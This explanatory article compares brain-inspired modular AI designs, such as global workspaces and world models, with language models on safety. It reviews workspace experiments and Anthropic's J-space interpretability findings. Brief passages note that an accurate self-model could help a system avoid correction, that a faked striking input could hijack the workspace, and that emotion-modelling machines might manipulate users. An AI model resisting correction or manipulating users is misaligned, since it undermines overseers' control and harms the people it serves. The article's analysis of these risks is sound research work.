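# Multimodal, brain-inspired AI architectures and how their safety compares with that of language models

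## What is being compared, and what is claimed for it

A brain-inspired AI architecture has separate parts for perception, memory, planning and action, roughly as an animal brain does, and connects them through a shared internal channel. Researchers propose such designs as an alternative to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They argue for these designs on grounds of both ability and safety. On safety, they expect a system of distinct parts, trained on seeing and acting, to fail in more familiar ways and to be easier to steer and inspect.

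### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network converts each token into a latent vector, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents the token internally. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bank" therefore comes out differently after a passage about rivers than after one about loans. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

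Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that fix what each layer does. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the training procedure minimises the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which measures how badly the model predicted each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. When someone uses the finished model, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The text so far, up to a limit called the context window, serves as short-term memory, and the weights normally stay fixed.

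Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole outputs, such as answers that are correct or that people prefer. This training encourages chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, object that reinforcement learning alters the same network that learned to predict, so that the network no longer models its data faithfully and mixes perception with action.

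An encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector that the network can process alongside the vectors for words. It can do the same with short slices of a sound recording. A language model that also takes images is a vision-language model, and one that turns images and instructions into robot movements is a vision-language-action model. Chatbots also act, by producing special tokens that call software. Rao and colleagues call these pseudo-actions because no separate controller computes them.

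The relevant comparison is between one network trained mostly on text-like sequences and a system of distinct parts trained on perception and action. The labels "language" and "multimodal" don't capture this difference, because the leading models of late 2026 are no longer text-only. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It groups Google's Gemini, which handles several modalities, with GPT-4 as a large model trained end to end. It acknowledges that such models perform very well, but objects that their internal computations remain entangled and opaque.

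### The parts of a brain-inspired design

The alternative designs draw on five ideas, though few use all of them. A module, such as a vision network, is a part with its own task and internal representation. A shared workspace is a representation of limited capacity that several modules read from and write to. A world model is a learned predictor of how a situation will change, usually given an action. Built-in drives are signals, comparable to hunger or pain, that mark some situations as good or bad before the system has learned anything. A self-model is the system's representation of its own body, attention, knowledge or behaviour.

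The world model departs furthest from next-token prediction. The term has several meanings in the industry; the computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), uses it for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Rao and colleagues make the idea exact with two functions:

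ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)  and  aₜ = π(sₜ)

The policy π chooses an action a, and the world model f predicts the next state from a and the current state s. A language model's training loss has no separate variable for the action. In the brain, motor regions send a copy of each impending command, called an "efference copy", to other regions, which use it to predict sensory input. Rao and colleagues want AI systems to have the same connection so that they can compare their predictions with what happened.

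The proposal also allows for language models. A language model could be one module among others, alongside vision and touch. Or it could be separate from these modules, read compact summaries of the world model's state and put them into words, while the other networks handle everything physical.

### Global workspace theory and an early robot

The shared workspace comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux proposed a neuronal model of it in 1998. According to the theory, many specialist processes run in parallel in the brain. They compete, and sometimes cooperate, for access to a workspace, and the winning coalition broadcasts its information to all the specialists. A person is conscious of what the workspace broadcasts, while processing that stays within a specialist remains unconscious.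 Engineers borrow this pattern of information flow because it filters many parallel results and passes only the most relevant to the rest of the system. The safety argument does not require that their machines be conscious.

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, combined global workspace theory with the theory that thinking is internally simulated interaction with the environment. He tested the architecture on a simulated two-wheeled robot among three coloured cylinders. The robot's narrow camera view showed only the cylinder straight ahead. When this was the green cylinder, the robot's reactive circuit favoured a right turn, but a stand-in for the basal ganglia, brain structures that select among actions, vetoed it. Meanwhile, the image of the green cylinder entered the workspace and was broadcast to three association areas,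 one of which linked a right turn to the red cylinder. The red cylinder's image then took over the workspace and a group of "punish" neurons became active, which lowered the priority of the right turn. The system then simulated a left turn, which brought up the image of the blue cylinder. "Reward" neurons became active, the veto lifted, and the robot turned left. The whole process took 23 cycles, or about 17 seconds on Shanahan's computer.

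This was a very small demonstration, using a network of almost 40,000 artificial neurons. A training script had supplied the associations in advance, including the fact that red is bad. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but leaves open whether a system could learn the associations unaided. Shanahan also conceded that the rehearsal skipped large parts of the space of possible plans and handled incomplete information poorly.

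Shanahan was writing about cognition, but the robot illustrates the later safety argument. An observer can identify the neurons that encode its likes and dislikes. The patterns in its workspace are laid out like a camera image, so the observer can see which outcome the system is rehearsing, and a veto can block a rehearsed action before the robot carries it out. Keeping these properties is difficult in a system that is large, learns for itself and represents more than the robot's three cylinders.

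Several groups have since trained engineered workspaces, in which competition and broadcast are explicit components. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) distinguishes these from language agents whose workspace is simply text passed between model calls. Ordinary language models are harder to classify, because researchers found in 2026 that they develop a workspace-like J-space. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the J-space holds only a few dozen active concepts at a time.

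### Four claims about safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of about a hundred pages, is the fullest statement of the safety case. It assesses eight ways in which neuroscience might help and sorts the benefits under headings from a 2018 DeepMind framework: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people meant) and assurance (checking that a system works as intended). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, April 2026), a report that grew out of a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation, presents the current case. Anthony Zador also contributed the roadmap's chapter on evolution, so the two documents are not fully independent. The literature makes four claims, about errors, goals, self-models and inspection, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

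The claim about errors rests on grounding, the connection of words to perception and action rather than only to other words. In Rao and colleagues' example, a language model can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one and relies only on word associations. Zador and colleagues say the same of "heavy", a word that a child meets after months of picking things up. On this view, an agent that has learned the effects of its actions could recognise some of its own false predictions because they violate basic physics. LeCun also counts hallucination, the confident production of false content, among the faults of language models, and Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* mentions health care as a field where it could be dangerous.

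This mechanism applies to only some errors. A model of how objects behave might help detect a sentence in which water runs uphill, but it offers no obvious way to detect an invented court case. Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. Rao and colleagues cite the poor results of reasoning models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the best models of late 2026 largely solve.

Mineault and colleagues call a mistake that no human or animal would make an "alien error". Their standard example is an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it gives too much weight to the background. In an essay for The Transmitter, one of the roadmap's authors describes a model that correctly recognises a photograph of a chihuahua but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds imperceptible noise. Both systems were trained on pictures, so training on images alone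 evidently doesn't prevent such errors.

The roadmap's remedy is to train in the order evolution followed, with movement and basic sensing first and language last. A toy calculation supports it. Finding one target among N two-way choices can take 2ᴺ attempts, while k intermediate goals reduce this to k · 2^(N/k). For 20 choices in five stages, that means 80 attempts instead of about a million. This saving requires the designers to know intermediate goals that lie on the right path, which is unproven for an evolutionary curriculum.

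On goals, proponents start from the brain's dedicated reward circuits. Mineault and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the human brain's reward functions, they could build the useful ones into AI and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Many human drives are homeostatic, meaning that the reward shrinks as the need is met. Water, for example, stops being rewarding to someone who has drunk enough. An AI with such a drive would get less reward from each additional paperclip, unlike the machine in the well-known thought experiment that turns the whole world into paperclips. The roadmap also summarises a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who distinguishes a large learning subsystem from a small, genetically fixed steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes would reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral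 intuitions, edit them and install them in AI.

Zador and colleagues instead draw on the motor system. They recommend placing low-level controllers with formal safety guarantees, comparable to spinal reflexes, beneath learned policies that adapt to new tasks. This requires much less knowledge of the brain than Byrnes's plan does, but a guarantee about joint forces provides little assurance about the goals of the learned policies.

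The roadmap itself supplies strong reasons for caution. Explicit goals still need a rule for trading them off. Suppose an engineer writes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a single loss:

L = β₁Law₁ + β₂Law₂ + β₃Law₃

Practical experience suggests that one term would dominate the others, and that it would be very hard to find weights that satisfy all three when they should. No one can yet infer the brain's goals from its activity either. Scores for how closely vision models match brain recordings have stayed flat for about six years. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English matched brain responses equally well, so the match could not show which objective the brain uses. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that human drives are also an uncertain template, since people wage war and favour their own group.

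The claim about self-models is less developed. Zador and colleagues observe that people who have never done plumbing know they haven't, whereas current AI has no comparable sense of the limits of its competence. They attribute this to the lack of a record of what the system has and has not experienced, and of a grounded world model against which it could check its answers. Rao and colleagues attribute AI's missing sense of agency and responsibility to its lack of control over an environment. A system that receives copies of its own commands would at least have information it could use to distinguish its own effects from outside events. A workspace might help by making one module's state available to the rest, including whichever part reports on the system. These arguments are based on how the systems are designed, and they are better evidence of a difference from language models than of a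 safety advantage. An accurate self-model could help a system admit ignorance, but it could equally help the system work out how to avoid correction.

The most direct appeal of the modular design is ease of inspection. Cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of how a mind processes information, consist of distinct modules with clear interfaces, so Mineault and colleagues expect engineers to be able to verify each component separately and place monitors and safety constraints at the interfaces. They add that most such architectures to date cover a narrow set of tasks and took experts years to build by hand. Even with a clear interface, an inspector would know where to look but not what the vectors there mean. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* raises a similar problem with trained workspace models, because the usual tests establish that a system depends on the workspace channel but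 not what the channel carries.

The single network of a language model is more organised than this contrast implies. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced which neurons language models use across 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that draw on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that draw on different networks. Separate parts can therefore arise without a designer, but they lack the labelled interfaces that would make them easy to check.

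Another problem for the whole programme is that neural recording is improving more slowly than AI computing power. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the capacity to record from neurons doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. They call many of the approaches speculative and say that the field still lacks a theory of when and why imitating the brain makes a system safer. Zador and colleagues also warn of new hazards. Machines that model emotion might manipulate their users, and machines that keep learning after release are hard to certify because the system in use is no longer quite the one that was tested. Yet continual learning is one of the abilities they most want to add.

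AMI Labs, the Paris company that LeCun founded after leaving Meta in November 2025, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it had no product or research results at the time. The company promises world models that predict the consequences of actions and plan accordingly, for uses where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", as its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, put it in Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026).

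## How separate senses are joined in an engineered workspace

A vision network and a language network represent the same scene in incompatible formats. One might use 12 numbers and the other 768, and the third number in one list does not correspond to the third number in the other. The networks therefore need a common format before they can share a workspace. Several recent experiments create one with a design called the global latent workspace. VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed this design in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* as a way to implement global workspace theory with existing neural networks.

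### The global latent workspace

The design starts with modules that engineers have already trained for separate tasks, such as recognising images, processing language or controlling a robot arm. Later implementations freeze the weights of these modules. For each module, engineers train a small encoder network that converts the module's latent vector into a vector in the shared space, and a decoder that converts shared vectors back into the module's format. An attention mechanism selects which modules may write to the workspace at a given moment. A fusion step merges their contributions into one vector, which is broadcast to all the modules through their decoders.

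VanRullen and Kanai expect the shared space to have about as many dimensions as one module's latent space, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all the modules' spaces combined, so the modules have to compete for room.

In their example, the vision module recognises a tiger, and the broadcast produces a vector for the word "tiger" and a motor plan for running away. The system runs only if the motor module is connected to the workspace at that moment, and it speaks only if the speech module is. Engineers could therefore intervene between the plan and the action, much as the veto does in Shanahan's robot.

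However, the proposal leaves open how the attention mechanism should learn what to connect, with candidates including self-prediction, survival and an agent's reward. A mechanism trained on reward would connect the motor module whenever doing so had led to reward in training, whether or not it was safe. VanRullen and Kanai would also give very striking inputs a "master key" to the workspace, whatever the current task. This would let a fire alarm interrupt other tasks, but anyone who could fake a striking input could also get it into the workspace.

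They predicted that linking the senses would make each module more robust, even against adversarial attacks such as imperceptible noise that makes a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. The workspace experiments described below tested missing inputs, random noise and ordinary corruption, but not adversarial attacks. Freezing the modules also means that a vision network that makes errors unlike a human's will still make them when it is connected to a workspace.

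### What the training losses enforce

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a version with a vision module and a language module. They trained its encoders and decoders with four losses. In the table, x is the vision module's vector for an image and y is the language module's vector for the matching caption. The encoders are eᵥ and eₜ, and the decoders are dᵥ and dₜ. Each loss also applies in the other direction, from text to images.

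| Loss | Training target | What it enforces | Needs matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | dₜ(eᵥ(x)) ≈ y | The workspace vector for an image is enough to produce its caption | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | eᵥ(x) and eₜ(y) point the same way if they match, and are unrelated if they don't | Both modules use the same code | Yes |
| Demi-cycle | dᵥ(eᵥ(x)) ≈ x | The encoder keeps what the module knew | No |
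| Full cycle | dᵥ(eₜ(dₜ(eᵥ(x)))) ≈ x | Translating to the other module and back returns the original | No |

The training procedure minimises a weighted sum of the four:

L = λ₁Translation + λ₂Contrastive + λ₃Demi-cycle + λ₄Full cycle

The losses reinforce one another. If the contrastive loss has made eᵥ(x) equal to eₜ(y), and the demi-cycle loss has made dₜ(eₜ(y)) equal to y, then dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = dₜ(eₜ(y)) = y. The system can therefore translate the image into its caption without direct training in translation. Because the demi-cycle loss needs no matched pairs, the system can learn much of this from unpaired images and captions.

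A workspace trained with cycle losses still needs some matched pairs. Devillers and colleagues give the example of matching the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A system that sends a to 2, b to 3 and c to 1, and reverses each step correctly, satisfies both cycle losses even though every match is wrong. Two correct examples would settle all three matches. A workspace can therefore be internally consistent and still be wrong about the world, and only outside data can correct it.

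The main test used Simple Shapes, a set of 500,000 images, each 32 pixels square and showing one coloured egg, triangle or diamond on a black background. The language module received either a list of exact attributes, such as position and rotation, or a computer-generated English sentence. With the attribute lists, a system trained with cycle losses on 5,000 matched pairs translated about as well as one trained without them on 30,000. With English sentences, the cycle losses reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of 4.5. On a second set, 200,000 images of a simulated factory floor where only a table changes, the reduction was by a factor of about 4 to 7. These savings depend on plenty of unmatched data, and Devillers and colleagues estimate that about 50,000 unmatched examples would have been enough for Simple Shapes.

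The researchers also removed losses one at a time to see which ones create a shared code. With translation alone, the vectors for an image and its caption didn't line up, because each encoder and decoder could use a code that only they shared. The researchers then trained a classifier on image vectors to pick the odd one out of three objects, and tested it on text vectors. It worked well only with workspaces trained on both translation and contrastive alignment. With the others, its accuracy fell considerably, though it stayed above the one-in-three expected from guessing.

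Contrastive alignment alone wasn't enough either. In classifying shapes by matching images to captions, the contrastive-only version scored 87.2%, against 97.5% with translation added and 98.6% with all four losses. Devillers and colleagues ran each experiment on these synthetic images only once, so small differences like the one between the last two scores could be chance. They also trained workspaces on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and used the workspaces' vectors to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The full version again did better, with 55.7% accuracy against 50.3% for the contrastive-only version.

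### Learning with one sense and acting with another

If two senses share a code, a skill learned through one should work through the other. Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, tested this in two simulated settings. In one, the agent had to move a shape to the centre of the image and turn it to point upwards. In the other, it had to drive a robot to a table on a factory floor. The agent received either an image or a list of attributes. The researchers trained a workspace, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on workspace vectors from only one of the two inputs. They then gave the policy the other input without further training.

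The policy performed almost as well with the new input, in both settings and both directions. This held even when only a quarter of the factory data, or a hundredth of the shape data, came in matched pairs. A rival method that aligns two separate autoencoders transferred well in only one of the four combinations of setting and data supply. A contrastive-only workspace and a workspace without cycle losses failed in all four. According to Maytié and colleagues, the contrastive-only version failed because nothing required its encoders to keep the details that the policy needed. The full workspace keeps them because it must reconstruct each input. The results are averages over five training runs.

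This suggests that an agent could keep working when one sensor fails and another takes over. It also means that bad behaviour learned through the camera would carry over to every other sense. But the test was easier than a real sensor failure because the attributes came straight from the simulator and were exact, including the position and angle that the task depends on. Real senses overlap only partly. A microphone can't detect an object's colour, for example, and a workspace can't restore information that no sensor captured.

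### Combining inputs that may disagree

In the version that Devillers and colleagues built, only one module can write to the workspace at a time. Later versions combine several inputs with the formula

z = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ), where gᵢ = eᵢ(xᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the encoded input from module i. The weights wᵢ are zero or positive and add up to one, and tanh keeps each number in the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose that a workspace has two dimensions, and that vision contributes (0.8, −0.2) and the attributes contribute (0.6, 0.0). With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is (0.7, −0.1), and tanh turns it into a workspace vector z of about (0.60, −0.10). If a fault changes the vision vector to (−1.0, 0.9), the same weights give about (−0.20, 0.42). If a positive first number meant that an object was on the right, the system would now place it on the left, even though the attributes are still correct.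 Reducing the vision weight to 0.1 and raising the attribute weight to 0.9 gives about (0.41, 0.09), which puts the object back on the right and reduces the distance from the original workspace vector from about 0.96 to 0.27.

*Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) shows the effect of equal weights in a trained workspace built for an agent with a world model. The researchers gave the workspace an image and a list of attributes that disagreed about a shape's colour and size. When they decoded the result as an image, the shape's colour and size were halfway between those in the two inputs. A system that fuses inputs this way can represent an object that neither sense detected, and nothing in the fused vector marks it as a compromise. Engineers could check for conflicts by comparing the vectors before fusion, because the contrastive loss trains matching inputs to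 have similar vectors, but the researchers didn't test this.

The researchers also removed one of the two inputs from trained agents. Agents with a workspace still performed close to their original level, while those without one failed completely. However, the researchers reset the weights by hand, to one for the remaining input and zero for the missing one. The experiment showed that a workspace can work with one input if the missing input is given no weight, but it didn't show that the agent can work out which input to ignore.

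### Learning which input to trust

Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, trained a small network to choose the weights. It first fuses all the inputs equally to get a starting vector z₀. It then compares each encoded input with this vector, using two learned linear maps, K and Q:

sᵢ = K(gᵢ) · Q(z₀)  and  wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

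A higher score s gives an input more weight. The maps have to learn to recognize unreliable inputs, because similarity to the starting vector is a poor measure of reliability. In the example above, if K and Q left the vectors unchanged, the corrupted vision vector would score about 0.58, because its large faulty values dominate the starting vector, and the attributes would score about −0.12. Vision would then receive two-thirds of the weight.

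The researchers trained the system in stages to isolate the effect of this selector. They trained the workspace on clean data with random weights, froze it, and trained classifiers on its clean output. They then froze the classifiers too, corrupted some of the inputs and trained only the selector. On Simple Shapes, they used text, images and attributes, and added random noise to two of the three. For a more realistic test, they used MM-IMDb, a collection of about 26,000 films in which the task is to predict a film's genres from its poster and synopsis. They corrupted either the poster or the synopsis in up to four ways.

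The workspace system was compared with two established fusion methods, GMU and DynMM, which learned their representations and selection strategy together on corrupted data. All three systems struggled when the level of corruption in the test differed from the level in training, but the workspace system did better than the others at most of the unfamiliar levels. Its selector also transferred to classification tasks it hadn't trained on. In another test, one type of input was always corrupted during training but was sometimes the only clean input during testing. Accuracy fell by less than five percent in that case.

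The selector for Simple Shapes has 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU. This count excludes the workspace and classifiers that the researchers had trained earlier. On the film data, the selector has 0.06 million of the system's 7.98 million parameters, while GMU has 5.01 million in total and DynMM has 4.48 million. The advantage is that engineers can adapt the system to a new kind of fault by retraining one small part.

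The film test was also fairly mild. The heaviest corruption lowered performance by only 7%, whereas the strongest noise on Simple Shapes reduced it to the level of guessing. The selector gave corrupted inputs less weight as the corruption increased, but the correlation was −0.64 on Simple Shapes and only −0.29 on the films. The level of corruption therefore explains less than a tenth of the variation in the weights on the films, which are the more realistic setting. The weights are convenient to monitor because there is one for each sense and they add up to one, but a low weight on the camera would be weak evidence that the camera had failed.

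A selector can help even when nothing is corrupted, because some films are easier to classify from the poster and others from the synopsis. On clean film data, a selector trained together with the workspace raised the F1 score, a 0-to-100 measure of classification accuracy, from 60.4 to 65.3. The best competing system in the comparison scored 63.3. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because their workspace used the genre labels as a third input during training and some of its competitors didn't. The score also depended heavily on the frozen modules. With an older pair of image and text networks, the same design scored 53.5, slightly below a comparable system.

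### Carrying out a sequence of operations

A workspace can also pass intermediate results from one module to the next, so that a system can solve a problem in steps. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, tested this with addition. Their system has an input module that reads a digit, an increment module that adds one to whatever is in the workspace, and an output module that gives the answer. A router, which is a small recurrent network, sets a gate for each module at every step. The next workspace state is the sum of what the modules contribute, each multiplied by its gate:

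W(t) = g₁ · input + g₂ · increment(W(t−1)) + g₃ · output

To add 3 to 2, the router opens the input gate to put 2 into the workspace. It then opens the increment gate three times, which changes the 2 to 5, and opens the output gate. The system keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 9 plus 4 gives 3. The router learned this sequence from errors in the final answers, without examples of the correct order of steps.

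In the simplest version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the three modules by hand, and the system got every sum right. In a second version, the input was an image of a handwritten digit, and the increment module learned its operation while the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates. The router then learned to produce that sequence itself, and the system got 90.0% of the sums right.

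The researchers also left some numbers out of the training data to see whether the system had learned a general procedure. For example, they trained it to add the numbers 1 to 7 and then tested it on adding 9. It did better than an ordinary recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in all but one condition. However, this comparison used the version with hand-built modules, which included a perfect operation for adding one. The other networks had to learn that operation. The result therefore supports building in the right operations at least as much as it supports the workspace.

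The system is unusually easy to inspect because a person can count how many times the increment gate opens and decode the workspace into a picture of a digit at each step. However, the workspace contents can be misleading on their own. In the version with handwritten digits, the router often kept incrementing after it had given the answer, and the later workspace states decoded into meaningless shapes. These states did not affect the output because the output gate was closed. An observer therefore has to follow the gates as well to know which contents affect behaviour.

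### Workspaces made of slots

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) trained the specialists together with the workspace, rather than using separate networks that had been trained earlier and then frozen. What each specialist does emerges during training. In one version, a specialist is a position in a transformer's input, such as one patch of an image.

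The workspace is a small set of slots, each holding a vector. At every step, the specialists compete to write to the slots, and then all of them read from the result. If the rows of M are the slots and the rows of R are the specialists' current states, the writing step is

M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q is computed from M, and K and V are computed from R. The softmax function turns the match between each slot and each specialist into a set of weights that add up to one. A stricter version lets only the few best-matching specialists write. Because Q depends on what the slots already hold, the current contents influence what enters next.

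A workspace with few slots saves computation. Standard attention compares every specialist with every other, which takes a million comparisons for 1,000 image patches. With eight slots, writing to the workspace and reading from it take 8,000 comparisons each.

The number of slots in a workspace can greatly affect performance. Goyal and colleagues trained a model to predict the paths of bouncing balls and measured how cleanly it separated the balls, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. Limiting capacity can therefore help, as global workspace theory suggests, but only within a narrow range that designers must find by trial. Other gains were smaller. In videos where an object moves around and sometimes disappears under another, a transformer with a workspace located the object 71.3% of the time, against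 70.8% for a standard transformer, a difference within the margin of error. On pairs of Atari games, adding a workspace to a modular agent improved the median score by 11 to 13%.

The slot design is harder to inspect than the global latent workspace. In VanRullen and Kanai's global latent workspace, each input has a known source, and a decoder can turn the shared vector back into an image or a description. In the slot design, researchers find out what the specialists do only after training. When Goyal and colleagues trained a model to draw rows of handwritten digits, one specialist became active mainly for the digits and two others for different parts of the background. Their roles were more distinct than those that developed in the same model without a workspace.

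### How large the tests have been

All of these systems are small, and none of the experiments used a physical robot. The workspaces for Simple Shapes have between 10 and 32 dimensions, and the one for the film data has 512, though some of the frozen networks attached to them are much larger. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* describes AFGW, a language model that goes further by letting its modules communicate only through a learned workspace. It has 6.9 million parameters, compared with billions in a commercial language model, and it answers questions about miniature worlds of four people, four objects and four places. Even at this size, a workspace may contribute little, since another model in the paper barely used its broadcast.

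None of these groups has scaled the design to nearly the size of a leading language model. In the abstract for an October 2025 talk, VanRullen still referred to "initial implementations" (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Guest Lecture by Rufin Van Rullen*, 2025). The European Research Council funds this work through a project called GLoW, which aims to build the global latent workspace directly into deep learning models, according to *AI-based architecture for robust and flexible cognition*, a page from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS. CORDIS also reports that the team scanned the brains of six people while each viewed more than 8,000 images or captions. The team found brain regions that represent the same content in either form, which makes them candidates for a biological workspace. This finding bears on whether the design resembles the brain, and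 only indirectly on whether it would make an AI system safer.

Adding more senses is also harder than the tests with two and three inputs suggest. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained their workspace on every possible combination of the available inputs. Three inputs have 7 combinations, but ten have 1,023, so a larger system would have to train on a sample of them. Their selector is easier to extend because it applies the same map K to every input. In a test on Simple Shapes, they trained the selector on two types of input and then added a third. It weighted the new input appropriately for whether it was clean or noisy, although the underlying workspace had already learned to encode all three.

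## The workspace that language models develop on their own

Engineers chose where to put the shared channel in the systems described so far. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published evidence that a similar channel had formed inside Claude during ordinary training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) call it the J-space in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It consists of internal directions that represent words the model is poised to say, whether or not it says them. This weakens a central contrast between brain-inspired designs and language models, because a network trained on text can evidently acquire some workspace functions without anyone designing them.

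### The Jacobian lens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies a token's vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vectors in earlier layers are harder to interpret because the remaining layers have yet to transform them. The Jacobian lens estimates what a vector in one of these earlier layers would, on average, lead the model to output.

The method starts with the vector h at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to this vector alters the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the size and direction of these effects. Gurnee and colleagues computed such matrices for a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

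J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

To read a vector, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own output step, where W is the output matrix and norm rescales the vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of words. A vector may push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one prompt, so averaging keeps the effect that holds across many contexts. This identifies what the model could talk about in a suitable context. Even with ten prompts, the lens did better than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly and gives mostly noise in early layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output and tends to skip the intermediate steps.

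Researchers can also use the lens to edit a vector. Suppose a vector has a coordinate of 3.0 along the direction for "spider" and 0.2 along the direction for "ant". Researchers can swap the two numbers and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model's answer changes to fit the new animal, the answer depended on those coordinates.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so combinations of the lens directions could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is not a separate part of the network with its own neurons.

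### Five functions of a workspace

Global workspace theory holds that a person can report consciously accessible information, summon it deliberately, reason with it and apply it to many tasks, while routine processing runs without it. Gurnee and colleagues tested all five properties, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four results are more informative than the one on verbal report, where some link was to be expected because they had built the lens from the model's effects on its output.

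To test verbal report, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

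In the test of deliberate control, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" was the top word in the lens across a range of layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. The output contained only the copied sentence. Control was imperfect, since telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent but did not remove it. Flatly telling the model not to think about the concept had little effect compared with merely mentioning it.

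To test reasoning, the researchers used prompts with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the direction for "spider" wasn't simply encoding the answer "8".

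The same representation can serve several tasks. The researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

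The test of routine processing used passages in Spanish. After the concept "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, however, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been about equally visible in the lens whether the model was answering these questions or continuing the passage. A concept may therefore be readable in the lens but play no part in the model's current task.

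Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Multiple-choice answers and sentiment classification barely changed. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and performance on summarising and translation fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written chain of thought apparently stores some of what the J-space would otherwise hold.

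These results fit the theory's division between flexible and automatic processing, but Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make the match with the theory partly true by definition.

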